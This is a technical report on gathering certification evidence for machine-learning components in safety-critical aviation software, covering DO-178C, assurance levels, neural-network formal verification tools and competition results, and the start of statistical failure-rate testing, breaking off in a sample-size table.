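# Choosing formal methods and testing tools for machine-learning components in safety-critical aviation software

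## What is random in a machine-learning component, and what aviation assurance asks of software

Formal methods and testing tools are two ways to gather evidence about software. A formal method proves a mathematical statement about a program, such as that its output never exceeds a given limit. A testing tool runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the engineers expected. Aviation authorities approve airborne software on such evidence, mostly under the DO-178C standard, which assumes that people write down what the software must do before they write it.

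To build a machine-learning component, engineers collect examples, such as camera pictures with the runway marked in each, and an optimisation program adjusts a large set of numbers until the component's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a runway, and the developers state the quality of the result as a rate, such as the proportion of runways found in a set of pictures. Regulators call one or more such trained models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, a machine-learning constituent. Published accounts differ on what is random in a constituent, and which established methods still give meaningful evidence about it depends a good deal on the answer.

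Sources disagree about whether machine learning is random, but much of the disagreement arises because some describe the learning algorithm and others the trained network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aerospace, railway and car industries, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues) describes the trained network, which is deterministic if it does not train during operation, since the same input gives the same output. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the outputs of such systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". The remit on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European working group drafting an aviation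 standard for machine learning, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI.

### The network as a fixed function

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the outputs a₁, …, aₙ of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training sets), adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

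output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research cooperative, shows a small example network with three inputs, three hidden layers of six units and two outputs. This network has 102 weights and 20 biases. A network that processes images can have millions, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic.

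When training ends, engineers freeze the weights. The trained model is then a mathematical function f that gives one output for each input. A network that kept learning in flight would be a different function from one day to the next. Redman and colleagues conclude that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation will exclude such systems.

The output can look like a probability without being random. Many classifiers end in a step called softmax, which rescales the final numbers so that they add up to one. The result may be "runway, 0.93", and the same picture will produce 0.93 again if the classifier is rerun.

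### Where chance enters

**Training.** The training examples are a sample of the situations the aircraft could meet. The optimiser usually starts from randomly chosen weights and works through the examples in shuffled order. Two runs on the same runway pictures with different starting weights produce networks that disagree about some pictures. Delseny and colleagues divide the resulting error into three parts. Approximation error is the distance between the unknown target function and the closest function that the chosen type of network can represent. Estimation error arises because the function that best fits the sample differs from the one that best fits the full range of situations. Optimisation error arises because the optimiser may settle in a local minimum and miss the best fit to the sample. Estimation error changes with the sample, and optimisation error changes with the starting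 weights and the order of the data.

A claim about this kind of chance is true on average over training runs, or for a stated share of them, such as "in 95 of 100 draws of the training set, the procedure gives a network with an error below 2%". Such a claim describes the training procedure, so it matters to anyone who will retrain the network. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) lists robustness to changes in the training set among the challenges for certification. But the aircraft carries the network from one run, and that run could have gone badly even if the average is good.

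**Inputs in service.** Once the weights are frozen, most of the remaining randomness comes from the sensor inputs. Fog, low sun and the camera's limited precision all change the image. For example, a detector might report a runway whenever it receives one particular view of a motorway. The error is repeatable, and its frequency in service depends on how often aircraft encounter that view.

Forsberg and colleagues argue from here that only a statistical description of a network's function is attainable. They point to the size of the input space: an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 2²⁴ possible colours for each pixel, can take 2^6,291,456 different values, a number with about 1.9 million digits. Nobody will train or test on all of those. The argument holds for the question how often the network is wrong, and it does not hold for every question, because a proof can cover a set of inputs without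 listing its members. Two kinds of claim therefore make sense for a frozen network:

- for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a stated condition;
- if inputs follow a distribution D, the probability that f(x) is wrong is at most ε.

A claim about every input in X is a property and involves no probability, while a claim about inputs drawn from D is only as reliable as the match between D and the conditions in operation. In practice, both X and D come from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions and inputs in which the component is meant to work. Redman and colleagues took the concept from the car industry, where an ODD covers geography, road type, speed, weather and similar conditions.

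**Execution.** Engineers convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. A parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding and so the last digits of the output. Stray radiation can also flip a bit in memory, and Forsberg and colleagues note that neural-network accelerators are vulnerable to such faults because of their large buffers. Variation in timing also matters, and *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) lists predictable execution time and mathematical robustness as mandatory for inference hardware in aviation.

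This source of randomness is the easiest to remove by design. The Air Current, a trade publication, says in its glossary that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. Where some rounding variation remains, a claim can still cover every input if it includes a tolerance: for every input and every possible order of execution, the output stays within δ of the value defined by the trained model. Claims about bit flips need a probability, as do claims about other hardware faults.

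Some models draw random numbers by design. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates. In a vision system, engineers may use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same picture through the network many times and switches off a different random selection of units each time. Forsberg and colleagues describe how the mean and variance of the results serve as a measure of confidence. The output of such a model for a given input is a distribution, so the natural claim is a probability over the model's own draws. Because the draws normally come from a pseudo-random generator, engineers can also treat its seed as another input and require a property to hold for every picture and every seed.

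Zietsman (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a trained neural network breaks the rule "same input, same output", and cites the sampling of language models in support. The example is sound for language models but does not apply to a frozen runway detector that draws no random numbers.

### Assurance levels and failure probabilities

Aviation assurance contains probabilities of its own, and they attach to something else. Safety engineers begin with the functions of the aircraft and work out what happens if each one fails. They grade every failure condition by its severity and, as Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, explain, assign it a probability per flight hour that the design must meet. The severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), the grade that sets how rigorous development must be. For large aeroplanes the customary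 figures are these:

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Target, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| D | Minor | – |
| E | No safety effect | – |

The limit in the top row is about one event per billion flight hours. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly that many hours.

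A component's DAL depends on its use, not its technology. Luettig and colleagues built a neural-network system that identifies which lamp someone has plugged into a shared aircraft computer from the lamp's current and voltage. If the system detects nothing, the failure has no safety effect in cabin lighting but is hazardous in emergency lighting. If it mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, it could cause a fire, which is catastrophic. Luettig and colleagues assign DAL D to the cabin lighting and DAL A to the emergency lighting.

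The targets apply to failure conditions, and engineers calculate whether a design meets them from the measurable rates at which its hardware wears out or breaks. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level. A program fails when an input reaches a mistake in its design, not through wear, and the same input will make it fail again. Redman and colleagues describe the software part of the safety assessment as purely qualitative. They say it assumes that development at the assigned level gives enough confidence to exclude a design error that contributes to a hazard.

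A frozen network also fails in this way, so its determinism does not set it apart from ordinary software. But its developers know that it makes errors, because they have counted them on test data. Redman and colleagues quote the software researchers Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who hold that one must assume a learned component "will periodically fail". If a detector gets one picture in a thousand wrong, nobody can still assume that no relevant error remains. Someone has to quantify the software's contribution to the risk or show that the errors cannot do harm, and conventional practice makes no provision for such a number.

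### Requirements, tests and traces

Confidence in conventional software comes from requirements. Developers refine the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and these into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They derive tests from the requirements, and they link each requirement to its code and test cases and each piece of code back to its requirements. Zietsman notes that code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding, even if it works correctly. A further check, structural coverage, records which parts of the code the tests have exercised.

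The requirement that an altitude alerter sound when the aircraft strays more than 300 feet from the selected altitude leads to one comparison in the code and to tests at, say, 299 and 301 feet. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and tests, or trace them back to the requirement. A reviewer can't trace an individual weight in a runway detector, such as 0.37, to a requirement in this way, and Bezzecchi and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to certification. DO-178C still works for the program that carries out the multiplications and additions, but that program would be much the same whether the weights were good or bad.

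### The concerns that industry recorded

Redman and colleagues wrote for a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, Thales, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Only two of the eight concerns they list, the error rate and repeatability, involve chance. They write that claims of repeatability may not deserve trust, even when the network is fixed after training, because engineers may not fully understand its internal states. This worry seems misplaced as stated, because engineers can check repeatability by running the same input again on the same hardware, whether or not they understand those states.

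The other six concern behaviour that comes from data. Because a network's weights do not describe what it is meant to do, engineers may be unable to meet the DO-178C objectives on low-level requirements or to show that the network contains no unintended function. Collecting training data for every routine and emergency condition may not be feasible, and recorded or simulated data must represent the real system over its whole range of conditions. Snow, an unusual viewing angle or a scratched lens can degrade the input. A slight change in the input can also produce an unexpected and wrong output. Redman and colleagues therefore call for formal guarantees from automatic tools, since no human can reason through a large network by hand. They also argue that the training set cannot replace the missing specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents future inputs.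 They consider the current guidance necessary but insufficient.

A year later the standards bodies reached much the same position in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, which EUROCAE issued as ER-022. The announcement of EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021) describes it as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns as being that specifications consist of data, training data may not be sufficient, unintended behaviour is hard to predict, and designers and users find outputs hard to explain. It also says that statistical performance measures bring uncertainty into the deterministic systems around the component, and that safety analysis has to account for this uncertainty. EUROCAE lists ED-324, the standard that should address these concerns, as a draft with a target publication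 date of 31 December 2026.

Engineers can seek the missing evidence through five competing approaches, which examine different objects. Formal verification of the trained network tries to prove that the function f has a property for every input in a set. Statistical methods bound how often the frozen model fails on a distribution of inputs. Coverage-guided and search-based testing looks for individual inputs on which the model goes wrong. Probabilistic verification of the control loop covers the aircraft, its sensors, the network and the controller as they interact over time, and represents the network's errors as probabilities. The last approach leaves the network largely unexamined and verifies a monitor, which is conventional software that checks the network's output in flight and switches control to a simpler backup when the output is unsafe.

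## The case for proving properties of the trained network

*DeepSafe* (2017), a paper on checking networks against small input changes, points out that engineers train and test a network on finite sets of inputs. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and supporters of formal verification base their case on this difference. A network with frozen weights is a long formula, so a proof can establish a property of it without testing every input, just as one can prove that x² is never negative without trying every number x.

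Proofs are also attractive in aviation because they can help address the industry's concern about unintended functions. Cofer (2023) shares this concern in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Tests derived from requirements mostly check the behaviour that engineers had in mind, while a proof that an output never leaves its permitted range also covers inputs that nobody thought of.

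### From a requirement to a set of constraints

An engineer gives a verifier the network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives an example for a surrogate model, which is a network that stands in for an existing calculation. Take a reference input x. The input set Ω contains every input z within 5% of x, and each output fᵢ(z) must stay between a lower limit lᵢ(x) and an upper limit uᵢ(x). The worst overshoot at z is

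g(z) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(z) − uᵢ(x), lᵢ(x) − fᵢ(z) )

and the property holds exactly when g(z) ≤ 0 for every z in Ω. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls steady output under expected fluctuations of this kind stability, and it keeps the word robustness for acceptable output in adverse conditions. Verification researchers usually call the same property local robustness.

The verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each specification in the contest's standard file format describes what would count as a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

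### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The proof attempt that takes the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y ≤ 1.5. It allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which can't happen because x₁ − x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

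Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 everywhere, which proves the requirement. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and took two short calculations. Automatic verifiers do the same kind of work and differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose the cases.

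### How the tools work

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that everything in a network except its activation functions translates into linear formulas that must all hold at once, which linear programming handles well. Each ReLU activation function adds two cases, because its output is zero if its incoming sum is negative and equals the sum otherwise. Two ReLUs give four combinations of cases, and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number.

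Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to put off most of these choices. Their solver extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear constraints. It treats the incoming sum and the output of each ReLU as two separate variables, which, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, may disagree for a time. The solver then proceeds as follows:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs.
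2. Look for a ReLU whose output does not match its incoming sum, and correct one of the two values.
3. Restore the linear constraints that the correction broke, and repeat.
4. If the corrections do not settle the matter, split a ReLU into its two cases.

In the small network, the solver looks for values with y > 1.5. It might first try x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₁ = 1.6 and h₂ = 0. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1.6. Correcting h₁ to 0 pushes h₂ above 1.5, which is also wrong. The solver then splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂, finds a contradiction in both cases, and reports that no counterexample exists. In larger networks, many ReLUs never need a split, and most of the reduction in work comes from skipping those splits.

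**Mixed-integer programming.** Here the verifier hands the problem to a general optimiser for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the incoming sum z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The verifier adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and describes the output h by four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

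The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The optimiser maximises the output over the input set. For the small network the maximum is 1, so the property holds. The method depends on good values for l and u and suits networks of modest size. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, use it only for smaller networks.

**Bound propagation.** The interval calculation above is the simplest form of bound propagation. Better versions carry straight-line bounds from layer to layer. If the incoming sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

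αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, the inputs cancel and y ≤ 1 follows without any split. Intervals had lost the link between h₁ and h₂, and the straight lines keep it. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α automatically to tighten the result and runs the calculation on graphics processors. Other tools propagate geometric shapes called zonotopes or star sets for the same purpose.

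**Branch and bound** splits the inputs into cases when straight-line bounds are too loose to prove a property. For example, suppose the network has a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), and its output is h₁ − h₃. The true maximum is 0.5, but the best straight-line bounds give 0.75, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.6. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives a proof. If the difference is negative, both units are zero. If it is positive, h₁ equals the difference and h₃ is at least the difference minus 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5.

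Branch and bound automates this step. The tool computes bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the set, or splits one ReLU into its two cases, and computes new bounds for each part. It keeps splitting the unproved parts until none remain or it finds a counterexample. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones.

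### What soundness and completeness cost

A sound verifier never declares a false property true, so any approximation it makes must overestimate the range of possible outputs, as the interval bound of 2 did when the true maximum was 1. This overestimation leaves some true properties unproved. A complete verifier settles every property it accepts, given enough time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the description of PyRAT as always sound, and complete for networks built from ReLUs. Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete, and it returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose.

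Ladner and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved on one set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 on the collision-avoidance networks described below.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but every known complete method, meaning one that always settles the question, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. One of the contest's benchmarks, proposed by Edoardo Manino, shows where the difficulty comes from. Manino started with random logical formulas. Deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes it true is a well-known NP-complete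 problem. He then built a small ReLU network for each formula, with one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and a second output rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. Verifying the network therefore determines whether the formula can be made true, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve this problem quickly for every formula.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to predict the running time for a particular network. Four tools settled all 100 of these networks in 2026, with formulas of up to 100 variables. But an applicant can't know in advance whether a proof will take seconds or never finish, which makes formal verification hard to fit into a certification schedule.

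### ACAS Xu, the first aviation case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified uses 45 neural networks to choose turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong left and right turns, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle.

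The properties are statements that a pilot would understand. In examples from the manual of CAISAR, an open verification platform, the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is near, and never orders a strong turn where a weak one would do. Another property is that the system should give no alert when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Ten such properties became a standard benchmark. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 separate proofs.

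In the original work, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed each tool 116 seconds per proof. Three tools settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and refuting 47 with counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN finished many of its proofs in about two seconds. ACAS Xu is therefore a solved problem for today's verifiers, and success on it is little indication of how well a tool will work on a camera-based function.

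The counterexamples may be as useful as the proofs. Cofer reports that Collins engineers used the verifier Marabou to analyse a different collision-avoidance network, built by Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The engineers had not intended this, and the head-on encounter is the more dangerous of the two.

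Such proofs concern single advisories, but a sequence of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 verified safety properties for ACAS Xu and list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the remaining challenges.

### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

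EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, summarises the best-known aviation study, a joint project with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for learned components. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace a part.

The network receives a window of recent sensor readings and returns one number. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, made three versions of the problem public, with 400 to 800 inputs and between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Engineers can check several kinds of property on them:

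- **Stability.** Between 2 and 16 of the inputs may vary by 5% to 40% around a recorded case, and the estimate must stay within set limits.
- **Monotonicity.** Inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must respond in the expected direction. If a signal of wear rises, for example, the predicted life should not rise with it.
- **If-then rules.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

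*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers checked a network against global requirements, which should hold for all permitted inputs. To make the requirements tractable, the engineers replaced each one with a set of local properties around the test data points. They first used bound propagation to look for proofs, then simulation to look for counterexamples.

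The EASA summary concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour against key certification objectives. It also says that the tools need to scale better and that models with many inputs need more research. The property definitions suggest that this limit is serious. A stability check varies at most 16 of at least 400 inputs, and the proof holds the others at their recorded values. In service, noise would affect every sensor reading in the window.

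The step from global to local also has no justification yet. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the step is feasible and to bound the error it introduces. Until then, ForMuLA gives good evidence about the neighbourhoods of the test points but only indirect evidence about the region between those neighbourhoods.

### What the tools could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is the best public measure of the field, because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and penalise wrong answers. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, where an instance is one network with one property and one time limit. These are the results of the six tools with the highest scores:

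| Tool | Main technique | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bound, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 736 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 1,382 |
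| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and units | 878 | 898 | 1,597 |

Some tools did not enter every benchmark, which lowers their totals. Ladner and colleagues note that, as in 2025, the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. NeuralSAT continues the approach of Reluplex, pairing the search strategy of an SMT solver with modern bounds. Vibecheck came second, although its two developers wrote it in about two months with an AI coding assistant. Several entries, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer, so an applicant would need more than a verifier's rank to justify trusting it.

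The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, as the winner's results show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Collins bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 350 s on average | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
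| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network has 138 million, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which use a more complicated kind of layer, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet they account for 77 of the 209 instances the winner left unsolved. ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the benchmark is a weak check on this result because its proposers had removed nearly every instance with a counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" would not have been penalized.

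The open instances overstate the difficulty in one respect, since several image benchmarks also exclude instances that simple methods could prove. The time limits are those of a contest, whereas an applicant for certification could let a proof run for a week.

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95%) in 2025 and 94% in 2026, but these figures are not directly comparable because the main track changed. It had 16 benchmarks in 2025, and those added to it in 2026 include the vision transformers and the traffic signs. Results were mixed on benchmarks that ran in both years. The winner settled 160 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100 in 2026, up from 129, and two more on Tiny ImageNet, but two fewer on the vision transformers.

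On the Collins bearing benchmark, the best tools settled all 62 instances in both 2025 and 2026. They proved 39 and refuted 23 in the first year, and proved 45 and refuted 17 in the second. The shift doesn't mean that the estimator improved, because a script can draw new properties at random around the test points. The counterexamples do show that the network violates a good part of the properties someone might reasonably require. On a second Collins benchmark, with 1.2 million inputs, the tools found counterexamples for all six instances in both years.

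Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed another benchmark, trained image classifiers with the best current methods for this purpose. One network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, 57.2% of the pictures were classified correctly and 35.5% could be proved to stay correct. Of 60,000 such checks across six networks, 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Randomised smoothing, a statistical technique, works on larger networks, but its guarantees hold only with a stated confidence.

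### Most proofs are local

Critics can accept every proof and still ask how much of the input space the proofs cover. A typical property covers a small box around one recorded input, so even a thousand such proofs leave the space between the boxes unverified. According to the proposal for cersyve, a VNN-COMP benchmark, most benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, consider only small disturbances around data samples or a part of the state space.

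Supporters reply that global proofs are possible when a network has few inputs. The cersyve networks control simulated systems with two to six state variables, and the properties must hold over the entire bounded state space. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. Clavière's work for Collins, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, goes further by dividing a low-dimensional input space into cells and deriving a mathematical bound on the generalisation error. The usual bounds are statistical and hold only at some confidence level.

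The reply is convincing for networks with few inputs but fails for those with many. If engineers divide the range of each input into ten parts, five inputs give 100,000 cells, which a cluster of computers can work through. The 400 inputs of the smallest bearing network would give 10⁴⁰⁰ cells. Cofer makes a similar distinction in the talk, saying that networks with a few well-defined scalar inputs could support functions up to DAL A, with formal methods as one way to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Cofer says that complex networks, such as those for vision, "will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives".

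### Nobody can write down what a runway looks like

A proof requires a formal definition of correct behavior. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is near" can be written as a range of distances. For a runway detector, the natural requirement is "for every picture that shows a runway, the network reports it", but nobody knows how to express "shows a runway" as constraints on pixel values. An exact definition would be a perfect runway detector. Cofer cites the difficulty of writing requirements, along with size, as the reason perception is the hardest application to verify.

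The common way to avoid defining the object is to start from a picture that a person has labelled and require the same answer for all pictures close to it. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a simplified object detector, requiring that at least one predicted box still identify the object with enough confidence under any small change to the pixels. The winning tool proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 instances. Proving this shows little about correctness on pictures that aren't close to a labelled one. If an engineer leaves out the label and requires only stable output, a detector that never reports a runway passes every check.

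Researchers have also tried to describe input changes in physical terms. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the input set covers the pictures a camera could take as it moves or turns slightly, and the best tools settled 99 of 100 instances. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which an approaching aircraft covers in less than a microsecond.

Generative models can make it easier to state properties of networks that take images as input. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak proposed a benchmark based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures. They used a version that joins the controller to a second network, which generates the picture for a given position. The combined network has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The property to prove is that the steering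 output stays close to a simple linear formula. The best tools settled all 60 instances, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

Proving properties over generated pictures replaces the missing specification with an assumption about the picture generator. The proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, but a real camera will also capture scenes the generator never learned, such as a wet surface or a vehicle in view. Engineers would have to measure how well the generated pictures match real ones, which no verifier can do. For perception, proofs can currently support narrow claims about stability, but the claim that the network finds runways needs other evidence.

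### A proof ignores how likely the inputs are

A proved property holds for every input in the set, so nobody needs to know how often each input occurs. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the failing input occurs, and that input may describe a situation that can never arise.

Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, regards this as a central practical difficulty. Engineers usually approximate the operational design domain (ODD) by taking the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allowing every combination. Many of these combinations are impossible because physical measurements depend on one another. For example, separate ranges for altitude and outside air pressure would allow sea-level pressure at 10,000 metres. A counterexample at an impossible point is irrelevant to certification. Liu proposes using the convex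 hull of the data instead, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, and reports that leading verifiers can work with it directly.

A box that is too large can only cause false alarms, because a proof over the box also holds for the realistic inputs inside it. A hull fitted to the data gives fewer false alarms, but real flights may produce inputs outside it, which the proof does not cover. An applicant who uses the hull would therefore need to check in flight that each input lies within it.

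Probability also enters when a proof covers only part of the ODD. Let V be the set of inputs for which a verifier has proved the property. Then

P(violation in service) ≤ P(input outside V)

and the right-hand side depends on what the aircraft encounters, which no analysis of the weights can reveal. For a network with five inputs and a proof over the whole ODD, it is the chance of leaving the ODD, and it may be very small. For a vision network with proofs around 10,000 test pictures, it is close to 1, because a new picture will hardly ever match a test picture to within 1/255 in every pixel. The bound is then useless, even if all 10,000 proofs succeeded.

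## The case for measuring failure rates with statistical guarantees

Supporters of statistical evidence propose to measure directly how often a runway detector will fail on the images it receives in service, which proofs covering small changes to test images can't show. Engineers draw test cases in the proportions they expect in operation, count the errors, and calculate an upper limit on the error rate that holds at a stated confidence level.

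Their argument starts from the form of the requirement. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, but an engineer can require that a detector miss fewer than one runway in a thousand, and anyone with enough labelled pictures can test that. The frozen network is deterministic, yet it still has a failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines it as

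P(failure) = Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] · P(x)

The network's weights determine the first factor, which is 1 for each input x that the network gets wrong and 0 for the others. The second factor is the probability that x occurs, which depends on where and how the aircraft flies. Supporters argue that the evidence for a requirement stated as an error rate should also be an error rate.

Testing a network's failure rate statistically requires no access to its weights. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, stress this advantage for commercial models whose suppliers keep the internals secret. The VGG-16 proofs of 2026 show that the limit they give for tractable proofs, a few thousand neurons, is out of date. But the number of test cases that a statistical claim requires does not grow with the size of the network.

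### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a limit p₀, engineers choose n so large that a component at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3/p₀

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀ when p₀ is small. The 95% means that, on average, at most one in 20 tested components with a failure rate of p₀ or more will pass. It is not the probability that a particular component has a failure rate below p₀.

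| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Duration if each trial is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ (DAL C target) | 300,000 | 34 years |
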